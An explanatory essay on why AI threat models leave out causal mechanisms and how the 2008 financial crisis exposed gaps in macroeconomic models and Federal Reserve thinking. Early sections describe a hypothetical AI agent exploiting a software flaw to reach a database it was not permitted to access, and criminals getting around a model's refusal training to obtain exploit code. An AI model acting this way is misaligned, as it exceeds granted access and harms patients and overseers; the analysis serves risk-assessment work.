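# How AI threat models come to leave out a mechanism, and how surprises get them revised

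## What is an AI threat model, and what does it mean to leave out a mechanism?

An AI threat model describes who or what could cause serious harm through an AI system, by which steps and under which conditions. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, use threat models to decide what to test before a release, what to watch for afterwards and which safeguards to pay for. Governments use them to decide what to regulate. Developers tend not to test for or guard against a harm that their threat model leaves out.

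The term "threat model" has no settled meaning. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. It treats threat modelling as the branch that usually involves an adversary who intends the harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. A wider sense of "threat model", in which the cause can be a thing as well as a person or group, suits AI better. An AI system acting on its own can do damage that nobody wanted, and an analyst who has to start by naming an attacker can't record that risk.

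### From starting condition to harm

A mechanism, or causal channel, is a chain of causes that leads from a starting condition to an outcome. The following invented case uses the steps listed under cyber offence in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. The starting condition is a publicly available model that can find unknown flaws in software, and a criminal group that could not find them unaided. The group points the model at a program that many hospitals use for patient records. The model finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it. The group uses the code to break into one hospital and, since extra copies of the model are cheap to run, 200 others the same night. Staff lose the records, operations stop and patients die.

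Each link depends on a condition. The group must get around the model's training to refuse such requests. The hospitals must be running the program without a fix and have poor backups. If any condition fails, the chain breaks or the damage shrinks, so a mechanism shows where someone could intervene, which a list of dangers does not.

Writing out the chain also shows that a capability test covers little of it. Touzet and colleagues argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a capability score is one input to a risk model. A developer who tests whether the model can write exploits has measured one link, but has learned nothing about the group's motives or the hospitals' backups. Developers do try to describe whole paths. Meta, for example, starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could produce them, though *Evaluating AI Providers'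 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that Meta could identify the individual steps more precisely.

A risk framework is a developer's or government's written set of rules for which AI risks to assess, how to assess them and what to do about the results. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual steps. A company names its key risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this type in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the hospital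 case, the threshold might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without expert help, and the safeguard might be to restrict that ability to vetted users.

The threat model gives the reason for such a threshold, and the framework attaches a duty to it, so a mechanism can be left out of either one. California's legislators limited "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. A company that fully complies with the statute could understand how harm might build up over thousands of small events and still have no rule for it.

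### Three ways to leave a mechanism out

Suppose the hospital case involved no criminals. A software supplier asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, to tidy up some patient data. The agent lacks access to one database, but it finds a flaw in the software that guards the database and uses that flaw to get in. The capability and the flaw are the same as before, but there is no attacker, so a filter that blocks malicious users would not prevent the breach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, records that models have already exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

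A threat model could lack this channel for three reasons. The mechanism may be undiscovered, meaning nobody has thought of it. It may be neglected, meaning researchers know about it but the model in use does not include it. Or it may be underweighted, meaning the model includes it but with far too small an effect. This division follows *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015), which sorts surprising extreme events into those unknown to everyone, those known to others but not to the assessors, and those the assessors judged too improbable to worry about.

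*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts how Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the conduction of heat. His estimate left out radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth. Nobody yet knew of this mechanism, so checking the calculation more carefully would not have fixed the estimate.

The same paper also describes the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which comes closer to neglect. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to the paper, they understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to which Aven was a main contributor, gives a more everyday example.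 A man drinks from a container that normally holds water but this time holds poison. Other people knew that this could happen, and a slightly more thorough assessment would have identified the risk.

Underweighting is harder to spot because the threat model still lists the mechanism. The Norwegian guide uses the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 as an example. Any analyst of offshore drilling lists blowouts as a risk, but this one surprised people because several failures combined. The crew misjudged pressure tests and missed signs of fluid entering the well, the diverter did not carry the gas away, and the valve meant to cut and seal the pipe failed. Analysts who notice such a combination normally ignore it because its probability looks negligible.

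A probability can look negligible when it is not if safeguards are wrongly assumed to fail independently. Suppose that four safeguards each fail about one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one attempt in a hundred uses a trick that defeats all four, they fail together about a hundred times as often, even though each safeguard still fails only about one time in ten. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. Tests on too small a scale can also make a probability look negligible. According to the Norwegian guide, the accepted view until about 1960 was that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments supported this mistaken view because they used too little gas.

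Aven separates the types because they require different measures, and the same seems true of AI threat models. The main resource against undiscovered mechanisms is open-ended research; the EU code, for instance, commits its signatories to some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. For a neglected mechanism, someone has to bring existing knowledge to the people who maintain the working model. For an underweighted one, someone has to re-examine an estimate that everybody regards as settled. Longer checklists help mainly with neglect, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that a taxonomy of risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

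Which type an event belongs to depends on whose knowledge is considered. When an event is called unthinkable, the Norwegian guide asks who finds it so. The answer also depends on scale. Analysts may rightly expect a major accident somewhere in the oil industry over the next ten years, yet it may take the crew of the platform where it happens entirely by surprise. For threat models, a surprise is an event to which the model in use assigned little or no probability, whatever people elsewhere believed.

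### When an omission is an error

All models leave things out. An account of the hospital attack that included the wording of the ransom note and the weather that night would be longer but no more useful. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a model is adequate rather than correct. A model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but useless for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that predicts only global averages may be adequate for some questions, but not for questions about the welfare of future generations, which depends on local temperature and rainfall.

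The purpose of a threat model is to guide decisions, which suggests that leaving out a mechanism is an error when including it would change a decision. By this test, a threat model can leave out the ransom note but not the agent that breaks in without an attacker, because a developer who took that possibility seriously would monitor agents at work as well as screen users.

Many of the exclusions in developers' frameworks are deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for covering only select risks. It argues that frameworks are most valuable where a model adds danger beyond existing tools, where the harm could be severe and large in scale, where a credible pathway leads to it, and where it could be sudden or irreversible. These are sensible reasons to limit coverage, but they do not settle whether a particular exclusion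 is harmless, since a slow harm can also call for a decision.

Analysts can test whether a mechanism would change a decision only if they already have some idea of the mechanism, so for undiscovered mechanisms the test works only in hindsight. For neglected and underweighted mechanisms, a rough estimate is often enough, because the analyst needs to know only whether an effect of plausible size would change the decision. The answer can also change while the threat model stays the same. Leaving out the agent that breaks in was harmless until AI systems could find software flaws, and then it became an error.

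### What a possible omission does to a risk estimate

Nobody can list the mechanisms that nobody has thought of. It is still possible to allow for them. Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a risk assessment never yields the probability of a catastrophe outright. It yields the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the assessment's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

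P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first term is the calculated risk, scaled down slightly for the chance that the argument fails. The second is the risk that comes in through the failure.

Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument behind this figure has a serious flaw, such as a missing mechanism. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.000099, to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The total is about 2 in 10,000, roughly twice the calculated figure. Including the possible flaw would reverse the decision to release the model if the developer's limit were 1.5 in 10,000, but not if it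 were 1 in 1,000.

More work on the calculation does not remove the second term. If the developer adds safeguards that cut the calculated risk to 1 in a million, and the other two numbers stay the same, the total is still slightly above 1 in 10,000. The second term matters more as the calculated risk shrinks. In the paper's example, a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if there is one, the probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. When the calculated risk is around 10 per cent, a correction of this size hardly matters.

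Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to gauge how often arguments are flawed. One statistical estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory is inadequate, the model built from it is inadequate, or the calculation contains a mistake. Kelvin's error was in the theory, while the Castle Bravo error was in the model. A missing mechanism is a failure of theory or model, so rechecking the arithmetic will not find it.

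A flaw in a risk calculation could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that when the calculated probability is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. In one of their own examples, though, the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, stood for five years, with the collider running, before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its reasoning. The repaired argument gave a lower risk than the original. A flaw in an argument for safety is a reason to trust the stated number less, but it is not evidence of danger.

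The least well-known input is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what its value is in the collider case, and AI developers can hardly estimate it any better for their systems. Another argument for safety can shrink the whole second term if it does not depend on the first argument. Two sets of tests derived from the same threat model do not provide this independence, because a mechanism missing from the model would undermine both.

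Few AI frameworks include a probability to correct. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which stand in for likelihood and severity. The same point applies to these thresholds, because developers can't conclude that the risk is acceptable when a model stays below the threshold unless the threshold covers the mechanism that matters.

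### Why macroeconomics is a useful case

Macroeconomists left out a mechanism, were surprised, and revised their models, and each step is documented. Before the 2008 crisis, the standard models in research and central banks gave finance almost no role, although economists had already studied how weak balance sheets and scarce credit can deepen a slump. The omission was therefore mostly neglect, which people can correct with knowledge they already have. Because the crisis exposed the omission at a known date, we can separate what economists believed beforehand from what they said afterwards. GARP's *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from a professional association of risk managers, notes that risk assessments and warnings preceded the crisis and went largely unheeded. Economists then published their revised models, so we can check what they added and whether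 the new models did better. AI has no episode this complete, because its most instructive incidents date from 2026 and developers are still revising their frameworks in response.

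## Why did standard macroeconomic models leave out the financial sector?

Before 2008, the standard tool for studying booms and slumps was the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. "Dynamic" means that the model follows an economy through time and the people in it plan ahead. "Stochastic" means that random shocks, such as an unexpected gain in productivity, keep disturbing the economy. "General equilibrium" means that the markets for goods, labour and capital must all balance at once, so a change in one affects the others. The modeller specifies what households and firms want and what limits their choices, works out the best plan for each, and adds up the results.

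Standard macroeconomic models left out the financial sector partly because they were built on earlier models that had left it out. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) traces them back to the "real business cycle" models of the early 1980s. In those models, households trade in perfectly competitive markets, and slumps are the economy's efficient response to changes in technology, so a government can only make things worse by fighting them. Data on individual households and firms later cast doubt on several of the assumptions, including perfect credit markets. The models also gave money no role, so they could not account for the common view that monetary policy had caused much of the US recession of the early 1980s. Economists responded with New Keynesian models, which kept the older core but made prices and wages slow to adjust. This change gave central banks influence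 over output in the short run but left the treatment of credit as it was.

### How the pre-crisis model works

*Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans, 2005) set out the version that became the core of the leading pre-crisis models. Its households earn different wages but insure each other so completely that they all consume the same amount and own the same assets, so one representative household can stand for all of them. In each period this household decides how much to consume, how much to invest in capital such as machines, and how much money to keep on deposit. Its lifetime income limits its total spending, but it never runs into a borrowing limit, so the interest rate alone determines whether it spends sooner or later.

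Firms rent capital, hire workers and set prices, but each firm can choose a new price only at random intervals. Wages are also reset at random intervals. In the 2005 estimates, prices last 2.5 quarters on average and wages 2.8. When the central bank lowers its interest rate, prices barely move at first, so the cost of borrowing, adjusted for inflation, falls. The household then spends sooner, and firms hire more people to meet the demand.

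Modellers could not solve the full equations exactly, so they approximated them with straight lines close to the steady state, the path the economy would follow if no shocks arrived. In the straight-line version, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect, and good and bad shocks of the same size have equal and opposite effects. Christiano and colleagues (2018) give three reasons for this choice: the approximation was very accurate for shocks of the size seen in the postwar United States, economists had good statistical tools for linear models, and computers could not yet handle large nonlinear ones. But a straight line has no thresholds, so it can't describe a bank run, in which little happens until confidence breaks and then a great deal happens at once.

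Economists also chose the model's parts by how well they helped it match past data. Christiano and colleagues (2005) first estimated how the US economy had responded to unexpected interest-rate changes between 1965 and 1995. After a cut, output, consumption and investment rose gradually, peaked after about a year and a half, and returned to their earlier path after about three years. A bare textbook model produces an immediate jump instead. To slow the response, they assumed that households grow used to their past level of consumption and find it costly to change the pace of their investment. They chose values for six parameters to match the estimated responses as closely as possible. They added frictions like these because they improved the match, and they got a good match without a working financial sector.

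*Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) estimated an extended version on seven US data series from 1966 to 2004: output, hours worked, consumption, investment, real wages, prices and the short-term interest rate. The only financial series is the interest rate, which the central bank controls. Bank lending, bank capital, house prices and household debt do not appear.

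### Which assumption removes the banks

The 2005 model does contain a financial intermediary. Firms have to pay their workers before they sell anything, so they borrow the wage bill at the start of each period and repay it at the end. The intermediary collects the household's deposits and lends all the money to firms. It charges firms the same interest rate it pays depositors.

That single interest rate leaves banks with no role in the model. A bank that borrows and lends at the same rate earns no margin. It also has no losses, because firms always repay, and no capital of its own to run out of. If households lent to firms directly, nothing important in the model would change.

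The loans are in the model to help explain why inflation responds so slowly to a rate cut, not to represent financial risk. Firms borrow to pay wages, so interest is part of their costs, and a rate cut holds those costs down. When Christiano and colleagues (2005) re-estimated the model without these loans, the average life of a price rose from 2.5 quarters to about nine.

Representing all households as one, like using a single interest rate, helped keep the financial sector out of standard models. Every debt is somebody else's asset, so the two cancel out when one household stands for everybody. Such a model cannot represent a fall in house prices that ruins indebted families while their creditors stay rich.

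### What a missing credit spread does to a prediction

A small version of the model shows what can go wrong. In basic New Keynesian models, total demand follows the equation

x(t) = E x(t+1) − (1/s)(i − E inflation − r)

Here x(t) is the output gap, the percentage by which output in period t is above or below its normal level. E marks an expected value, so E x(t+1) is the output gap people expect next period. The central bank sets the interest rate i, and i minus expected inflation is the real interest rate. The natural rate, r, is the real rate that would keep output at its normal level. The parameter s measures how reluctant households are to move spending between periods, so a larger s means spending responds less to interest rates.

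The equation treats the central bank's rate as the rate that everybody pays. In practice, households and firms pay more, because lenders charge for risk and for their own costs. Adding this credit spread, w, gives

x(t) = E x(t+1) − (1/s)(i + w − E inflation − r)

As a simplified example, let each period last a year and let s = 1. Output starts at its normal level, people expect it to be normal next year, and neither expected inflation nor r changes. Expecting trouble, the central bank cuts i by 2 percentage points. In the equation without w, output rises to 2 per cent above normal. But suppose lenders are frightened and the spread rises by 3 points at the same time. Borrowers then pay 1 point more than before, and in the equation with w, output falls to 1 per cent below normal.

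The model without the spread predicts a boost, and the model with it predicts a contraction. If everybody expects both changes to last two years, the disagreement doubles because expected output in the second year feeds back into the first. First-year output is then 4 per cent above normal without the spread and 2 per cent below normal with it. A central bank that trusted the first equation would think it had done more than enough, but under the second it would need to cut rates by 3 points just to keep output at its normal level. Since including the spread would change the bank's decision, leaving it out is an error and not a harmless simplification. In a full model inflation and expectations would also move, so only the direction of the example carries over to real economies.

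Smets and Wouters did include a term of this kind. If households have no consumption habits and s = 1, their consumption equation reduces to the equation with w, applied to consumption instead of output. They describe the term as a wedge between the central bank's rate and the return on the assets that households hold. A rise in it reduces consumption and lowers the value of capital and investment. But the wedge is a random disturbance, equal each quarter to a fraction of its previous value plus a new random draw, so falling house prices, bank losses and rising debt have no effect on it. An economist using the model could infer after the event that the wedge had jumped, but could not use the model to explain why, and would always forecast that it would fade.

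*Modelling the UK Banking Sector* (2010), an article in the *National Institute Economic Review*, makes a related criticism of the three-equation models then common in central banks, which covered demand, supply and the interest rate. It argues that a financial sector has no obvious place or use in such models. It adds that economists who build a model around equilibrium are unlikely to design it to handle disequilibrium, which is when finance becomes important.

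In ordinary times, leaving out the spread, w, causes little visible error, because it tends to move in the same direction as the central bank's rate, i. Bernanke and Gertler described two reasons for this before the crisis. A rate cut improves borrowers' cash flow and net worth, which makes them safer to lend to, and it may also increase the supply of bank loans. A cut therefore has more effect than the change in i alone would suggest. A modeller who ignores w can capture the extra effect by estimating a smaller s, as long as i and w don't move in opposite directions.

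### The course of the crisis

They did so in 2007 and 2008. US house prices had risen by a factor of about 2.5 between 1991 and 2006, then began to fall in mid-2006. The fall hurt shadow banks, lenders that do much of what banks do but without deposit insurance or assured access to loans from the central bank. Many had invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities. They paid for these long-term assets with short-term debt, so they depended on creditors to keep renewing their loans.

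Christiano and colleagues (2018) use a simple balance sheet to show why this was dangerous. Suppose the shadow banks have assets worth 120 and debts of 100. If creditors refused to renew their loans, the shadow banks would have to sell everything quickly at low prices, in a fire sale, but would still raise more than 100. Creditors would be repaid in full, so no run occurs. Now suppose house prices fall and the assets are worth 110. The shadow banks are still solvent, but a fire sale would raise only 95. A creditor can safely renew if it expects the others to renew, but if it expects them to refuse, it refuses too, because it would be lending to a bank with nothing left. A loss of 10 has made a collapse possible, and the linear models of the time could not represent such a change.

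Many economists, including Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve at the time, think a run of this type on the shadow banks set off the crisis, though its causes are still debated. The investment bank Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers failed in September. Shadow banks sold assets at fire-sale prices, which weakened everyone else who held similar assets, and lenders cut lending even to borrowers who had nothing to do with housing. The Federal Reserve lowered its main interest rate from 5.25 per cent in September 2007 to almost zero in December 2008, but the economy still shrank.

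### The theories that already existed

Bernanke had spent much of his academic career on a mechanism that could make such a slump worse. In 1999 he, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published a model of this mechanism, the "financial accelerator". In the lecture slides *Bernanke, Gertler, and Gilchrist (1999, Handbook of Macroeconomics)*, Sims (2021) calls their paper one of the most celebrated in modern macroeconomics. The model was New Keynesian, so it used the same framework as the standard models that left finance out.

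The accelerator starts from a conflict of interest. An entrepreneur knows more about a project than the lender does, and checking is expensive. If the entrepreneur has put in little money of their own, they have little to lose, so the lender charges more. The extra cost of borrowing, compared with a safe loan, is the external finance premium. The lecture notes *Advanced Macro* (2023) give the relationship in its linear form:

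E r_k(t+1) − r(t) = ν(q + k − n)

The left side is the premium, the expected return on capital minus the safe interest rate. On the right, q is the price of capital, k is the amount of capital and n is the entrepreneurs' net worth, all as percentage deviations from normal. The bracket therefore measures how heavily entrepreneurs rely on debt, and the parameter ν sets how strongly lenders react. The standard models in effect assumed that ν is zero, which leaves no premium and no accelerator.

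Suppose a firm owns capital worth 100 and has borrowed 50. If the price of capital falls by 10 per cent, the firm's capital is worth 90 but it still owes 50, so its net worth falls from 50 to 40, or by 20 per cent. The ratio of its capital to its net worth rises from 2 to 2.25, or by about 12 per cent. If ν were 0.05, the premium would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. Some of the firm's projects are no longer profitable at the higher borrowing cost, so it cancels them. Other firms do the same, demand for capital drops, and its price falls again. This reduces net worth further, and the cycle repeats.

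The damage from the loop depends on how strongly each round feeds the next. If every fall in price causes a further fall one-fifth as large, the total fall is 1.25 times the original. If each further fall is four-fifths as large, the total is five times the original. Economists who accepted that the mechanism existed could therefore still disagree about whether it mattered.

In *Credit Cycles* (1997), Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore described a different loop, which arises from limits on borrowing. Lenders in their model cannot force anybody to repay, so they lend only against collateral such as land, buildings or machinery. For example, if farmers can borrow up to 80 per cent of the value of their land, a farmer with land worth 100 can borrow 80. If the land's value then falls to 90, the limit falls to 72, and a farmer who borrowed the full 80 has to repay 8, perhaps by selling some land.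 The sale pushes land prices down, which lowers the limit for the neighbours too. A small shock can thus persist, grow and spread to other parts of the economy.

Both theories place the weakness among the people and firms that borrow, but in 2008 the critical weakness was among the lenders. Adding the accelerator to the standard models before the crisis would have shown how a slump could deepen, but it would not have produced the run on the shadow banks. Economists had a separate model of bank runs, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. Christiano and colleagues (2018) identify it as the main precursor of the financial crisis models developed after 2008.

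Hyman Minsky, an American economist who died in 1996, went further and argued that calm periods cause crises. When few loans go bad for several years, lenders relax their standards. At first most borrowers can pay both interest and principal out of income. Later, more of them can pay only the interest and must keep refinancing, as the shadow banks did. Eventually some can pay only if the price of what they own keeps rising, and a small disappointment is enough to make them default. DSGE modellers expected a new mechanism to be derived from households and firms that make the best possible plans, but Minsky set his out mainly in words.

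### The modellers' defence

In a reply to critics, Christiano and colleagues (2018), who helped build the standard models, accept that DSGE models failed to signal the growing danger of a crisis. They say this happened because the overwhelming majority of academics, regulators and practitioners had not realised that shadow banking had grown from a small sector into a huge and poorly regulated one. This seems fair as far as it goes, since a theory of runs would not have helped an economist who did not know how many institutions were exposed to one.

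They point first to history to explain why they put so little emphasis on finance. Before 2008, the postwar recessions in America and western Europe appeared to have little to do with financial trouble. The stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 had only minor effects on the wider economy. The crisis among US savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for housing, stayed local. A modeller who can include only a few frictions will pick the ones that appear to matter, and for decades those were sticky prices and wages.

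This defence depends on which countries and years are counted. The Great Depression, the subject of some of Bernanke's best-known work, falls outside the postwar data, and so does Japan's banking crisis of the 1990s if the sample covers only America and western Europe. Christiano and colleagues (2018) themselves estimate that a developed country has two or three full-blown crises per century. If crises arrive at random at that rate, a country has roughly a one-in-four chance of going through the 55 years before 2006 without one, so a quiet record was weak evidence of safety.

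They also argue that economists had tried adding financial frictions and found small effects. The accelerator in the 1999 model changes the response to shocks only modestly. They cite Narayana Kocherlakota for the view that credit limits of Kiyotaki and Moore's type have negligible effects. Michał Brzoza-Brzezina and Marcin Kolasa, whom they also cite, added each type of friction to a standard New Keynesian model and found that neither version fitted the data much better than the standard model did.

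I would have expected this to be the strongest part of the defence, but the evidence is thinner than it looks.

The comparison by Brzoza-Brzezina and Kolasa dates from 2013, and the study cited for the accelerator's modest effect dates from 2016, so neither could have guided modellers before the crisis. Kocherlakota's article, *Creating Business Cycles Through Credit Constraints*, did appear before the crisis, in 2000, but its abstract makes a milder claim than the later summary of it. In the abstract, Kocherlakota reports that credit limits can turn shocks into large, persistent and lopsided swings in output, but cautions that the size of the effect is sensitive to how the modeller specifies the economy, especially the shares of income that go to labour, capital and other inputs. This sensitivity was a reason to be unsure about the size of the effect, but did not by itself justify treating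 it as close to zero.

The later studies may still reflect what modellers had been finding informally for years. If so, several things went wrong. The standard models left out a mechanism that specialists knew about, the models that included it probably gave it too little weight, and hardly anybody knew how large the shadow banks had become.

### Was the method at fault?

Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, accepts that every model simplifies, but argues in *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2017) that DSGE modellers simplified in the wrong places. In his view, they simplified the parts of the economy that matter most in a slump and added complexity where a simple story would have done. He rejects the idea that they made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

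Credit is his main example. In the crisis banks could not get funds, and he argues that a theory without credit rationing is a bad one if the availability of credit matters more than its price. The objection also applies to the equation with w, where a spread makes credit more expensive but a borrower can always get a loan by paying the higher rate. During a run there may be no rate at which anybody will lend.

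Stiglitz also objects to how economists judged the models. Whether the economy grows by 3.1 or 3.2 per cent next year matters little to society, but a deep slump does lasting damage, so a good model should above all help people understand deep slumps. Some defenders reply that nobody designed DSGE models for once-in-a-century crises. Stiglitz compares them to a doctor who tells a seriously ill patient that he treats only colds. He adds that the models not only missed the crisis but rested on assumptions implying that it could not happen. In the models, shocks came from outside the economy and people's expectations were as accurate as the available information allowed, so a boom could not undermine itself.

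Paul Romer attacked the method on different grounds in *The Trouble With Macroeconomics* (2016), complaining that the models attribute booms and slumps to imaginary forces that no person's actions influence. The wedge in the Smets-Wouters model fits this description fairly well. Whelan's lecture for graduate students, *The Smets-Wouters Model* (2016), is far less hostile, but its list of weaknesses in DSGE models also includes their many unexplained, persistent shocks, along with their minimal treatment of banking.

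Karl Whelan nevertheless thinks critics blame the models for too much. New Keynesian models imply that governments should intervene systematically, so they did not support leaving markets alone. Central banks also had whole departments watching banks and financial markets, and these missed the danger too. He doubts that simple linear models can capture rare, highly nonlinear disasters, and expects even versions with better financial sectors to be poor warning systems.

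A milder verdict than Stiglitz's is that economists left the financial sector out of a framework that had room for it. The 1999 accelerator model supports this view, because it added a financial friction to a New Keynesian model almost a decade before the crisis. After 2008, other economists added banks and bank runs to DSGE models and kept the rest. Stiglitz calls such additions Ptolemaic, after the astronomers who kept adding circles to a model with the earth at its centre, but they do show that the framework could include a financial sector.

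The milder verdict seems to be right that the method allowed modellers to include lenders, but to understate how much it discouraged them. A modeller who wanted to add lenders had to derive their behaviour from individual choices, drop the simplifying assumption that households were identical, and still end up with equations that a computer could solve. Adding sticky prices took much less effort. The method also left modellers free to choose which facts to explain. American households had been saving less and less since the 1980s, probably in large part because credit had become easier to get. Explaining that decline would have meant modelling the lenders, but a DSGE model could pass for a good one without explaining it.

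## Why did central banks and the IMF not correct the omission?

Even if the standard models had no working financial sector, the US Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) employed people who could have made up for the omission. Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) point out in *What Were They Thinking?* that the Federal Reserve had some 2,500 staff supervising financial firms and about 500 economists, and was responsible for containing risks to the financial system as a whole. The IMF, which monitors the economies of its member countries and lends to those in trouble, published a report on global financial stability twice a year.

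Later studies attribute this failure to shared habits of thought, the way these institutions divided up their work, deference to powerful members and academic career incentives. The evidence for these causes varies a lot in quality.

### What the Federal Reserve's committee discussed

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, releases transcripts of its meetings after five years. These show what members said before they knew how events would turn out. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used them in *Seeing Like the Fed* to study why the committee was so slow to recognise the financial crisis. In an earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they ran a statistical procedure called a topic model on meetings held between 2000 and 2008. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without being given themes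 in advance. If members had often traced a path from foreclosures through mortgage securities to the wider economy, the words for these things should have tended to fall into the same group.

The committee discussed the issues that made up the crisis separately, and macroeconomics dominated the conversation throughout. In a close reading of the transcripts, the researchers found surprisingly little recognition of a serious meltdown, even after Lehman Brothers had collapsed. According to the 2017 article, the committee also generally interpreted uncomfortable facts positively.

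Fligstein and colleagues conclude that the committee made sense of events mainly through macroeconomic theory, which made it hard to connect those events to one another. They measured the separation of topics but inferred the explanation. A committee whose job is to set an interest rate would talk mostly about inflation and growth whatever theory its members held. To tell the two explanations apart, we would want to compare it with a committee that had the same job but different training, and the Federal Reserve's transcripts don't provide that comparison.

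Golub and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting words. Between 2003 and 2007, terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times per meeting, whereas subprime mortgages and the new credit instruments hardly came up before 2007. But they find less sign of academic theory. Members rarely mentioned academic papers. The efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information, never appears in the transcripts from 1996 to 2007, although critics often blame it for the crisis. Members could have relied on the hypothesis without naming it, but its influence would be hard to prove from what they said.

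The models' influence is easier to trace in the Greenbook, the staff forecast prepared for each meeting. Its projections came from the Federal Reserve's large model, FRB/US, in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers richer or poorer. In the January 2006 edition, 3 of the 51 pages of summary and forecast covered finance. Golub and colleagues classified the committee's references to the Greenbook from 2005 to 2007 and found that over 60 per cent were supportive. What the model left out was therefore missing from the forecast, and probably from the committee's discussion too. In September 2007 the research director, David Stockton, told the committee that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

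The committee did discuss housing at length in June 2005, when it heard five staff reports on the subject. One economist thought that prices might be as much as 20 per cent too high, while others thought the worries overstated. Governor Susan Bies noted that lenders were passing unusual mortgages on to investors, and asked where market discipline would come in. Governor Mark Olson wondered whether the people in that market would be the last to recognise the risk. One official mentioned that a bubble could end in a broad financial crisis. A colleague countered with simulations from the FRB/US model, which could hardly have shown such a crisis because the model did not include the channels that would produce one. Several members called the presentations comforting or reassuring. By the end of the second day even Bies was not "overly concerned", since banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

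Members at this meeting had many of the relevant facts but gave the danger too little weight, partly because the model they used left it out. The meeting is the best evidence that ignorance of the facts was not the main problem.

### Who was in the room

Another explanation is that the people who understood banks rarely talked to the people who set interest rates. Golub and colleagues report that senior staff from the supervision division attended only four of the committee's meetings between 1996 and 2007, including the last two of 2007, when the crisis was already under way. Members also spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so awkward points could easily go unanswered. For example, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked whether to break for coffee after Bies raised questions about the new market for mortgage securities in September 2005.

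The committee also made little use of its experience with a similar, earlier crisis. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a rescue by a group of banks. Governor Laurence Meyer called it an important episode to study. Apart from one conference call soon afterwards, the fund came up only twice in meetings up to the end of 2006, both times in passing.

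Britain had gone further and split the two jobs between the Bank of England, which set interest rates, and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied for the British Academy in *The Global Financial Crisis*, after a forum of people from finance, its regulators, academia and government. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. They put this down to a "failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

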